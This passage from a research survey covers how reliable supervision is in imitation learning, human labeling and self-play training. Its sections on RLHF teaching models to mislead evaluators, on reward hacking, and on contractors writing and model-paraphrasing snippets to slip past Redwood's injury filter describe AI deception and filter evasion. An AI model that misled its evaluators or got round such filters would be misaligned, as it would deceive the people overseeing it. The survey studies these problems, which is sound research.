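DAgger can fail even with perfect labels if the model is too simple. In one simulation by Laskey and colleagues, a robot had to reach a target but became four times as heavy if it crossed a boundary. The supervisor knew the best response on both sides, but the robot could learn only a single linear rule. Ordinary demonstrations stayed on the light side, and the robot learned well from them. With DAgger, the robot's early mistakes carried it across the boundary, so it had to fit one rule to both regions and never matched the supervisor.

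They also proved that this can happen with unlimited data. In their counterexample, a robot passes three forks and can learn only "always left" or "always right". Left is correct at the first fork, but anyone who tries to go left there slips to the right a quarter of the time. At the next two forks, the correct choice is left if the robot went left at the first fork and right if it went right. "Always left" is the better policy, averaging half a wrong choice per run, compared with one for "always right".

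Ordinary demonstrations eventually teach the robot to go left, since most of them contain three lefts, but DAgger can fail permanently. Suppose the expert slips in DAgger's only initial demonstration. The data then contain one left and two rights, so the robot learns to always go right. On every later run it goes right at the first fork, and the expert correctly labels the three states left, right and right. The rights therefore always outnumber the lefts by two to one. The risk of this failure is one in four with a single initial demonstration and falls to one in 256 with four. Laskey and colleagues note that a more flexible model would avoid the failure, though it might need more data.

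### Taking the controls

If the students struggled because they were labeling movements they could neither feel nor see, an obvious remedy is to let the person control the robot directly. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people rely on feedback from a machine to control it well, and they get none when labeling after the fact. In the version of DAgger where a coin toss decides whether the person or the robot has control, the switching feels like a lag in the controls and can make the person overcorrect. A similar lag can lead pilots to set an aircraft oscillating.

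In HG-DAgger (HG stands for "human-gated"), the expert watches the robot, takes over when it enters an unsafe state, steers it back to safety and then returns control. The system records labels only while the expert is driving. Kelly and colleagues compared this method with DAgger and behavior cloning on a two-lane road full of stationary cars, both in simulation and with a real car driving among simulated obstacles. Every method started from a policy trained on 10,000 labels and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than either alternative. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as the robot's share of control grew. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the expert's labels were deteriorating by then, though they didn't measure label quality separately.

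Live takeover also changes which states enter the training data, because the expert now selects them and will select only those that look dangerous early enough to act on. In a footnote, Kelly and colleagues call the method unsuitable wherever the expert "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations". If a dangerous state looks safe to the expert, the expert won't take over or correct the robot. After-the-fact labeling at least collects a label for that state, even if the label is wrong.

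People also react late to a robot's mistakes, usually by one to two seconds according to *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A takeover therefore shows the robot how to repair a mistake but not how to avoid it, and earlier intervention methods discarded the robot's actions during the delay. In Liu and colleagues' system, the user stops the robot and says what it should have done, such as move to its left. A language model then picks a better action from a list to replace the ones just before the stop. Success rates improved by 20% on average.

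Later methods differ in who starts an intervention and how much weight it gets. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a system called Sirius uses the history of interventions to estimate how reliable each stretch of data is, and weights the training examples accordingly. Other systems have the robot ask for help when its policy is uncertain. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) argues that a robot may not be uncertain at the same moments when a person would step in, and trains a model to predict when the person would intervene instead. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the person's corrections with the robot's actions instead of handing over control, so the person loses the uninterrupted control that Kelly and colleagues considered important. In all of these systems, training on a correction makes sense only if the person would do better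 than the robot at that moment.

### Making the task harder on purpose

In all the experiments described so far, the difficult states came from the robot's own errors, not from an adversary. In DAgger, the supervisor labels whatever states the robot happens to reach, whereas the generator in adversarial training would search for the worst ones. A few robotics projects come closer to adversarial training by deliberately disturbing the task.

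*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the supervisor's controls during a demonstration, so that the recording shows how the supervisor corrects small errors. To set the noise, the method first trains a provisional policy on a few demonstrations and measures how its actions differ from the supervisor's. It then gives the noise the same pattern as those differences and scales it to the error expected of the finished robot. The calculation does not account for how much noise the supervisor can handle.

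Four people with robotics experience used DART to teach a robot to clear a path through a cluttered cupboard to a mustard bottle. They each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each of three conditions. The robot succeeded 49% of the time with no added noise, 79% with moderate noise and 72% with twice as much. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the highest noise level may have been too much for the supervisors. With four supervisors and 20 test runs per policy, the seven-point difference could easily be chance, and even the highest level was much better than none. Still, one would expect a decline once the noise began to exceed the supervisors' skill. The proof that noise brings the demonstrations closer to the robot's own behavior assumes that the noise doesn't affect the supervisor, which Laskey and colleagues concede may not be true of people. A follow-up, *Disturbance-Injected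 Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (2022), identifies DART's assumption about the demonstrator's performance under disturbance as a key limitation.

*Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) replaces random noise with a human adversary. One person operates a robot arm remotely while a second person interferes. When the gripper comes within 15 cm of a piece of fruit, the second person may move or turn it. Once the operator has grasped the fruit, the instruction may change, for example so that an orange has to go onto a different plate. The operator responds in real time, and the whole recording becomes the demonstration, including the inevitable misses and the second attempts that follow.

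Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same robot model on 80 such recordings and, separately, on 120 ordinary ones with about the same total number of video frames. Average success across still and disturbed scenes was 89% with the adversarial data and 24% with the ordinary data. With only a fifth of the adversarial data, it was 65%. The model also learned to try again after closing its gripper on nothing, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to the recorded retries. They do not report a test with the misses removed, so it is unclear whether copying the misses did any harm.

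Much of the improvement probably came from more varied demonstrations. The ordinary recordings kept the fruit near the middle of the table, at one table height. Both models did well in tests that matched those conditions, and the ordinary one picked up the fruit in all ten trials and placed it in eight. But the ordinary model failed every time when the fruit could be anywhere on the table. A comparison with undisturbed demonstrations from equally varied positions would have shown how much the interference itself contributed. In a separate trial, a smaller model trained on disturbed demonstrations wavered when grasping objects at different heights. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's limited capacity to handle such varied states and inconsistent actions, which resembles the explanation that harder states account for the students' results.

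The adversary in this experiment was also mild. The second person was disturbing the operator, not searching for states in which the trained model fails, and had no reason to create a situation the operator couldn't resolve.

Red-teaming, the deliberate search for a system's failures, targets the trained robot. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to edit a robot's camera pictures, for example by changing the lighting or adding a bystander. It then measures how unfamiliar the edited pictures are to the policy and predicts from that how often the policy will fail. In more than 500 trials on real robots, the predictions were fairly accurate. Changing the table's height by a few centimeters cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made hardly any difference. The researchers then collected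 new training data in the three conditions with the highest predicted failure rates. The success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and also improved in others where they had collected no new data.

A person operating the arm would hardly notice a slightly higher table or a different background. Searches like this one find places where the model's error rate is high but the supervisor's is probably no higher than usual. By the arithmetic of disagreement, nearly all the failures they find should be real, and people can easily demonstrate the right behavior. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches over the shapes of objects instead, and finds deformations that cause catastrophic failures in grasping, insertion and drawer opening. A search over shapes could in principle produce an object that no gripper can hold, which would make the scenario ill-posed,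 but this one found serious failures even when limited to small deformations. The paper focuses on finding failures, not on collecting demonstrations to fix them.

### Folding better than the teacher

Robots will sometimes fail at things that people also find hard. In 2026, Ilia Larchenko entered a competition in which two robot arms had to fold clothes. He placed first of 62 teams in the simulation round and second in the final on real robots. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a search for situations where the robot failed, which were passed to a human supervisor, and what happened when the robot became more skilled than him.

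During the simulation round, the policy continually estimated its own chance of success. When that estimate fell sharply from its peak, the system saved the state of the cloth, because the drop suggested that the policy had just ruined a promising fold. Larchenko could load a saved state, spend a few seconds repairing the fold by remote control, and hand it back to the policy to finish. If the policy succeeded, the whole episode became a demonstration.

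This turned out to be of little use. Handling cloth through a simulator's interface is difficult, and the policy was also learning from the measured outcomes of its own attempts. By the time the tool worked, the policy folded better than Larchenko could by remote control. He presumably still knew how to fold a shirt but, like the students with the mouse, lacked a good way to show it. He might still have been better than the policy at rescuing a ruined fold, as Liang and colleagues' weaker teacher was on some bugs. The policy tended to fail outright in unfamiliar states, and Larchenko reports that the simulated policy never became good at recovery. His comparison, however, concerns folding in general, not recovery specifically.

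On the real robot, the same idea became one of the project's most useful tools. Larchenko controlled the robot's arms by moving a matching pair by hand, and used pedals to switch control between himself and the policy. He took over as soon as a fold began to go wrong, and collected 471 episodes this way. His corrections got the most weight in training. The weight of the robot's own actions fell toward zero over the five seconds before each takeover, so that the policy would not learn the moves that had led to trouble. He justified this weighting by arguing that a human correction is, by construction, better than what the policy was doing. That assumption was reasonable with the real arms but would have been a poor one in the simulator.

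He concentrated on the hardest starting positions, those from which the policy tended to fail, "but not too hard". That limit came from the competition's rules, which assumed that each garment would start out flat, and not from his own ability to fix the fold. Afterward he doubted the choice, because the starting positions in the final were mostly easier than he had expected. He suspects he would have scored higher by practicing clean folds from easy positions. If he is right, even good corrections of hard cases can be a poor use of time when common cases need more practice. But this is only a guess, since he ran no controlled comparison, and a software bug that skewed the joint readings by roughly 10%, which he discovered two days before the deadline, probably lowered his score too.

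## How often do human labelers get hard prompts wrong?

A person who can't fold a shirt by remote control can still see when the robot has folded one badly, but judging a language model's answer is often harder. A wrong answer may look exactly like a right one until somebody checks it, and labelers usually have only minutes to check. Most measurements of labelers' errors come from hard questions that no adversary selected.

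### Three minutes per story

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) scored human evaluators against known answers on two tasks. In one, a small language model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words). It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The evaluator had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read the passage.

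The other task used programming puzzles. The evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. The reference answers for the passages came from three to five people who read them without a time limit, and those for the programs came from an average of 34 tests per puzzle.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers for the reading task and kept the 35 who did well enough in a training round. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students, all experienced in Python. These evaluators judged outputs from the model before and after RLHF. For reading, they ran RLHF twice, once with a reward model trained on judgments of this task and once with one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved.

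| Task | Error rate before RLHF | Error rate after RLHF | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Random guessing would get half the reading questions wrong, so the evaluators were only seven to nine percentage points better than chance before RLHF. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, they did worse than chance.

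The programmers evidently misjudged many of the same programs. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with each other. If their mistakes were independent, the correlation between their verdicts would be only about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. They perhaps made the same mistakes because they tested the programs in similar ways. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. A second opinion from a similar programmer would therefore catch fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent.

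After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs, but the share that were correct barely rose. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. One evaluator was certain that a faulty program was correct. It had passed all four of the evaluator's tests but passed only 26.8% of the full set. Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it.

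### A reward model that never saw the story

Later evidence has weakened that conclusion. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the story. Each received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

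The model in training was also poorly placed to answer, because the code cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the version with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking (here, reward rising while accuracy falls). Because they had changed several things at once, they also ran the new setup without the stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing stories therefore explain why the model could not learn to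 answer correctly, but the fall in accuracy also depended on something else in the original setup.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as part of a realistic design, and the lead author pointed out that human judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in checking the arguments, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. They have the better case here, because a developer who noticed that a reward model lacked the text it needed to judge against would normally fix the problem.

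The critique by Chandna and colleagues is incomplete because they did not repeat the human study, the version with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They accept the general claim that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The error rates before RLHF are more reliable, because the evaluators did have the passages and their mistakes didn't depend on the faulty reward models. But they come from a few dozen hurried people judging a weak model whose arguments probably gave them little help. The scoring also treated "not sure" as a rejection. The programmers' 31% error rate is only slightly better than they would have gotten by rejecting every program unread. Chandna and colleagues found that about 35% of the starting model's programs were correct, so rejecting them all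 would have been wrong about 35% of the time.

The increase after RLHF is weak evidence about ordinary training, but it does show how people respond to a model trained by a supervisor that could not check its answers. In that situation, evaluators approved many more wrong outputs. (What such labels do to the model itself is a separate question.)

### More time and better judges

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare evaluators of different ability. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people much more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

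The freelancers ended up right 73–74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer, since 75% of those were right. Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Those who reported medical, legal or invented-language experience did not do significantly better, though a yes-or-no question about experience is a crude measure of expertise. In an earlier experiment with similar questions, people were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after about seven minutes with a weaker chatbot. The two experiments differed in too many ways for a fair comparison of time limits.

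*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) tested the effect of time more directly. People with enough time judged relevance and trustworthiness better than rushed people did. But among those with enough time, people who could consult a language model throughout scored 34% on trustworthiness, compared with 44% for those without one. The paper urges caution about this modest difference.

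Expert labelers should make fewer mistakes, but they are not easy to recruit. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Among native English speakers from a crowdsourcing site, self-described experts in the language were right 68.5% of the time and the others 69.0%. Local students who had relevant training but spoke English as a second language were right 80.8% of the time. According to the paper, the site's question about expertise in "English language" may not have made clear that it meant linguistics.

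Even specialists disagree on hard material. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several graders independently assessed AI-written solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was wrong. According to the paper, its regular graders are probably more reliable because they know their own problems better. Labels on reasoning are still likely to be much less reliable than labels on answers.

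Clear instructions can matter as much as skill. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered experts $250 an hour to judge answers on specialized subjects, with three experts per answer. All three agreed on correctness 61% of the time at first, and 75% of the time after the researchers improved the instructions. If the experts erred independently and equally often, each would have been wrong about 15% of the time at first and 9% afterward. The true rates could be higher if the experts shared misconceptions.

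Disagreement among labelers helps identify hard items. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers labeled TikTok material for hate speech. Pairs of labelers agreed 56–69% of the time on contested topics and over 90% on clear-cut ones. An independent expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of a sample, and on 96.3% of the items where the labelers had been unanimous.

Agreement between labelers is less reassuring when they are stating preferences. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared two experts' choices between model answers with those of two crowdworkers. Even when each pair agreed internally, the two pairs picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The groups disagreed about as often when the models were far apart in quality as when they were close. There is no answer key to show which group was right, but a developer would have trained on different labels depending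 on which group it hired.

### Snippets written to fool a filter

None of these studies used examples written to make a model fail. There is little direct evidence on how well people label such examples, and the clearest comparison dates from 2022, when Redwood trained its injury filter. Ziegler and colleagues chose the task partly because people without special training could recognize a failure. A labeler read three sentences from a story and then a continuation, and decided whether the continuation introduced an injury.

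At first, contractors wrote adversarial snippets by hand and could submit one if they believed it described an injury and the filter gave it a score below 5%. GPT-3 then paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the versions that still got past the filter. Later, contractors rewrote snippets that described injuries, using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. Labelers then judged the snippets without knowing where they came from.

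The labelers marked only 46% of the handwritten training examples as injurious, although writers were supposed to submit only snippets they considered injurious. For the tool-assisted rewrites in the training set, the figure was 62%. By the labelers' standard, the filter was right about many of its apparent failures. A writer trying to beat the filter has reason to interpret "injury" broadly, and softening an injury until it barely counts is probably one of the easier ways to lower the score.

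Two people labeled each snippet in the test data, and a third settled disagreements. Ziegler and colleagues report that the first two disagreed on 0.391% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones, or 26 times as often. Part of this gap arises because only 2.4% of the ordinary snippets contained an injury, so two labelers who nearly always answered "no" would nearly always agree.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Given the share of injurious snippets in each test set (84% for the adversarial one), kappa is roughly 0.92 for ordinary snippets and 0.62 for adversarial ones. The gap is smaller than the raw percentages suggest, but still substantial. A miscommunication with the vendor also left labelers of the ordinary snippets without an "unsure" option, which may have hidden some disagreements.

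If every snippet has a right answer, a disagreement rate of 10.2% means that labelers were wrong at least 5.1% of the time on average, before counting shared mistakes. The third label would have corrected some of these errors in the test set, but 89% of training snippets had only one label. If the adversarial training examples were no easier to judge than the test ones, at least one in twenty of their single labels was wrong. Redwood erred toward caution in uncertain cases by counting "unsure" as injurious during training.

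The examples also became more ambiguous as the filter improved. Of ten examples written against the original filter, the most blatant one a researcher found implied that a character had lost a hand. Of ten written against the final filter, the most blatant had a character arrive in the afterlife and see her father there, which only hinted that he had died. Redwood's researchers could still use their own techniques to find direct injuries that the final filter missed. Some of the ambiguity therefore arose because the contractors were running out of ideas, not because the filter had no clear failures left.

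### Did the attack succeed?

Redwood gave its labelers a detailed definition and a document of edge cases. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) suggests that labelers disagree more when the standard is vaguer. Crowdworkers tried to provoke language models into harmful answers, and three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 conversations by how successfully the attacker had made the model "say something bad."

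On a five-point scale, agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was poor, with a Fleiss's kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.32. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's rating raised it to 0.55. People may reasonably disagree about what counts as bad, so these figures aren't error rates. But disagreement affects training in a similar way to error, because the model receives one person's view of a disputed case as the correct label.

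More recent work suggests that agreement among labelers depends heavily on the standard they apply. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) counted an attack as successful if the model complied with the prompt's intent, and used human coders who knew the relevant language and culture. Agreement between two coders and an AI judge had a kappa of 0.962 on American examples but only 0.650 on Indian ones. One strict coder accounted for the lower figure, and moving the cutoff for success by one point on the rating scale raised it to 0.985. By contrast, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

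Few researchers check these judgments with people. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found human annotation in only 13. In their experiment, one researcher labeled 1,040 responses to an automated attack and compared the labels with those of eight automated evaluators. The evaluators all agreed with one another on 928 responses, but this high overall agreement concealed that they split on 39 of the 48 attacks the researcher considered successful.

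A single labeler's limited knowledge was also a problem for the researcher. A programmer can tell whether malicious code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible. Written criteria don't solve this problem, and a generator that searched for convincing falsehoods would be likely to exploit it. None of these studies varied labelers' time or expertise on adversarial prompts with known answers, so we don't know how many of the errors behind Redwood's 10% disagreement rate labelers would have avoided with more time or knowledge.

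## Do AI supervisors fare better on questions built to be hard?

An AI supervisor does not get tired, and it can answer the same question ten times at little cost. Some researchers have therefore removed human labelers. One language model writes the questions, a copy of it answers them, and the copy's answers serve as labels. Several groups have measured how the accuracy of these labels changes as the questions get harder.

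### Training on a majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with a single language model and made two copies, a questioner and a solver. In each round, the questioner writes mathematics problems and the solver attempts each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, meaning an answer that a model produced and that training treats as correct. If *p* is the share of attempts that match it, the questioner earns

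1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions. A question on which all ten attempts agree earns nothing, while one on which five agree earns the maximum of 1. The updated questioner then writes 8,000 new problems, and the system keeps those on which three to seven attempts agree. The solver trains on these, earning 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

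The reward favors an even split because of a mathematical result about how much a model can learn from a question. The guaranteed minimum amount is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. But *p* is the solver's chance of earning the reward, even when the pseudo-label is wrong. In that case, the solver may have a lot to learn from the question, but what it learns will be a mistake.

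The method's first three rounds raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score across seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1, without any human-written questions or labels. A fourth round lowered it to 46.5. A smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round.

### Hard or ill-posed?

A split vote can mean that a question is hard, but it can also mean that the question has no single right answer. Suppose the questioner writes these two problems:

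| Question | Ten answers from the solver | Pseudo-label | Reward before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In how many ways can six people sit at a round table if Ann and Ben must not be neighbors? Rotations count as the same. | 72 (five times), 96 (twice), 48, 120, 480 | 72 | 1 |
| In how many ways can you arrange six beads of different colors on a ring? | 120 (five times), 60 (four times), 720 | 120 | 1 |

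The first question is well-posed, and 72 is correct. The second is ambiguous, since the answer is 60 if you can turn the ring over and 120 if you can't. Both earn the full reward and pass the filter. Training on the second teaches the solver that 60 is wrong, although it is as defensible as 120.

Voting can also produce the wrong label for a well-posed question if enough attempts make the same mistake. If five attempts at the seating problem had left out the fact that Ann and Ben can swap places, the pseudo-label would have been 96, and the solver would have lost reward for correctly answering 72.

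Huang, Yu and colleagues expected their filter to remove many bad questions, because very low agreement often indicates that a question is ambiguous or ill-posed. That is true of questions that produce ten different answers, but a question with two reasonable readings, like the one about the beads, tends to produce agreement near the middle of the range the filter keeps.

### Label accuracy falls as questions get harder

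Huang, Yu and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels against GPT-4o's answers on 200 questions from each round. Agreement fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds. The solver from the first round scored 59% on the first set of questions and 47% on the third, which shows that the questions had become harder. Huang acknowledged in VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* that the decline in label quality is a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

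Two other projects found a similar decline. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had a model write and answer questions about images. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger text model with the same questioner reward as R-Zero and had people verify the reference answers.

| System | Source of the reference answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Later |
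|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | |
| R-Zero | Gemini | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% (round 4) |
| VisPlay | ChatGLM-Flash | 72% | 65% | 61% | |
| *Learning What to Practice*, baseline | Qwen3.8-Max, corrected by people | 83% | | | 65% (round 5) |

The two R-Zero rows come from the same paper and cover the same size of model, but they differ by 14 points in the third round. The samples were different, so the choice of reference model may not explain the whole gap. GPT-4o may have made some of the same mistakes as the solver, which would inflate the figures in the first row. Neither row accounts for questions with no right answer. If GPT-4o and the solver both answered 120 to the bead question, the label would count as correct.

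The human-verified row is the most reliable. It also shows that label accuracy depends on how the solver was trained. Wei, Ding and colleagues tested three solvers on the same 200 questions in each round. By round five, the baseline's majority answers were right 65% of the time. A second solver reached 72% after training on questions aimed at its recurring mistakes, which a separate small model diagnosed from its failed attempts. A third reached 75% with an additional filter that kept a question only if the leading answer had at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up.

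In the example above, this filter would keep the seating problem, where the vote was five to two, and drop the bead problem, where it was five to four. But it would also drop a well-posed question with one tempting wrong answer, and keep an ambiguous question if most attempts happened to rely on the same reading.

Falling label accuracy did not immediately make the solvers worse. The average score of VisPlay's smallest model rose from 30.6 to 47.3 over three rounds while the estimated accuracy of its labels fell by 11 points. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in the round when about half its labels were wrong, judged against Gemini's answers, whereas its smallest model began to decline after a round in which 71% of its labels were right. Huang, Yu and colleagues therefore doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the eventual collapse, and suggest that training only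 on self-generated data may reduce a model's variety or amplify its biases. This comparison rules out a single accuracy threshold at which every model collapses, but label errors could still be a major cause, since small models may tolerate fewer of them.

Label accuracy does not always decline, either. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that pseudo-labels became more accurate over three rounds even as the questions became harder. The method started with easy questions that had true labels, then selected from a pool of unlabeled ones, so it had no questioner that could be rewarded for inventing ambiguous problems. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which generates images as well as questions, scores were still rising in the fifth round.

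### Questions with no right answer

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds, sampled 200 questions from each, and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, judge whether each question was valid. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

The filter made this worse. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. An invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one, presumably because many valid questions were easy enough for the solver to answer consistently. The filter still has some value, because it selects questions of useful difficulty along with faulty ones that only look difficult. In R-Zero's own three-round test, removing it lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 47.4.

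These results also cast doubt on R-Zero's original accuracy figures. If nearly a quarter of first-round questions were invalid even before filtering, and the filter raised that share, then it is very unlikely that 79% of the labels were correct. GPT-4o and the solver probably agreed on some questions that had no right answer. This is only an inference, because the two papers used separate training runs.

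Li and colleagues also classified 1,317 invalid questions from R-Zero's training sets. Of these, 29% contained contradictions, 27% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% lacked necessary information. Most of the rest were garbled. No label could have been correct for the contradictory and unsolvable questions, which made up more than half of the total.

To test whether these questions did harm, Li and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The first also had 507 invalid ones, which GPT-5.6-Sol repaired for the second set while trying to keep the subject and difficulty the same. Scores were similar early in training and then diverged, ending at 46.5 for the original set and 49.9 for the repaired one. The untrained model scored 46.2, so training on the original set had produced almost no gain by the end. This is good evidence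 that invalid questions contribute to the decline, although a much stronger model rewrote the 507 questions and may also have improved them in other ways.

The questioner also repeated itself. By the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of the training questions. R-Zero's penalty for similar questions compares wording, so the questioner could avoid it by rephrasing the same exercise. This comparison split the most common type into 22 groups.

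### Training a solver to reject questions

Li and colleagues designed a new version, R-Quest, to address both faults. Before self-play begins, the solver practices on 1,943 of R-Zero's questions, which GPT-5.6-Sol has sorted into valid and invalid. It gets 1 point for a correct answer or for correctly replying "INVALID", loses 0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and gets 0 for any other wrong answer. The penalty is meant to stop it from rejecting every question it finds difficult.

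During self-play, the solver first checks each question nine times. If more than half reject the question, the questioner loses reward. Otherwise the solver makes ten new attempts, and the usual vote and filter follow. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and the questioner earns nothing for one that repeats an exercise.

R-Zero peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 by the tenth, 11.6 points below the untrained model. R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9, in the tenth round, 5.8 points above the untrained model. Scores collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but without the repetition check they declined only mildly and stayed above the starting point.

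R-Quest's questions also remained mostly valid, at 94.5% or more from the fourth round onward, compared with 49% for R-Zero in the tenth. When the final solver checked 297 questions held out from training, it rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but its reported balanced accuracy of 73% implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. Rejecting a valid question does much less harm than training on a contradiction, because the questioner can easily replace it. But if the valid questions the solver rejects are mostly the unusually hard ones, the questioner will learn to avoid hard questions.

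R-Quest kept its solver from deteriorating by rejecting ill-posed questions, but it did not solve the labeling problem. In the tenth round, its majority answers were right on only 55% of the valid questions. R-Zero's were right on 2%, or about two questions in a sample of 200, though this strict count treats missing answers as wrong.

R-Quest also depends on a more capable outside supervisor, GPT-5.6-Sol. This model taught the solver to recognize invalid questions and later measured how many of R-Quest's questions were valid. Any kind of invalid question that GPT-5.6-Sol fails to recognize would therefore be missed in both the training and the test. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the method works, because the benchmark answers do not come from GPT-5.6-Sol. Other methods use other kinds of outside help. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows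 the questioner a few human-written examples, and some systems generate only problems whose answers a program can check.

### When a model scores the answers

A majority vote only works when answers can match exactly, so for essays, advice and other open-ended tasks, a separate model has to judge each response. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play to such tasks with a judge that scores each response. The questioner gets a higher reward when the solver's responses score badly, so it can succeed by finding questions that the solver answers badly or questions where the judge scores good answers too low. As the solver improves and gives fewer bad answers, more of the questions that the questioner finds will be of the second kind.

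A fixed judge also limits how much the solver can improve. Once the judge can't detect the differences between the solver's responses, the solver can no longer learn from their scores. J-Zero therefore retrains the judge in every round, using pairs of responses ranked by how they were produced. It assumes that the solver's answer is better than the questioner's, because only the solver has practiced answering, and that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subproblems is better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt. The rankings don't use the judge's scores, so its existing biases don't feed directly into its new training data.

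J-Zero kept improving through at least ten rounds, while the comparison systems began to decline after two. It beat them by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended ones. But the rankings are only correct on average. If a question is too hard for both the questioner and the solver, both answers in the pair may be wrong, and the judge will learn to prefer the solver's kind of error. A judge could also learn to favor assembled answers for being longer or more thorough, whether or not they are correct.

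An answer key makes judging easier, but AI judges still struggle with hard problems. In the Olympiad audit by Ballon and colleagues, Omni-Judge, a small model trained to grade such problems, was nearly always wrong when it disagreed with GPT-5 mini, the better judge.

The gap between the two judges' scores also widened with difficulty for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2.5 points on the easiest quarter of the problems to 6.7 on the hardest, and for DeepSeek v3.2, from 3.1 to 9.7, as it had for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap reversed for GPT-5, which Omni-Judge scored 2.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest problems and 2.3 points higher on the hardest. As a result, the judges gave GPT-5 similar overall scores even though they disagreed on 338 of its 4,181 answers. A developer who compared only these overall scores could have concluded that the judges were interchangeable.

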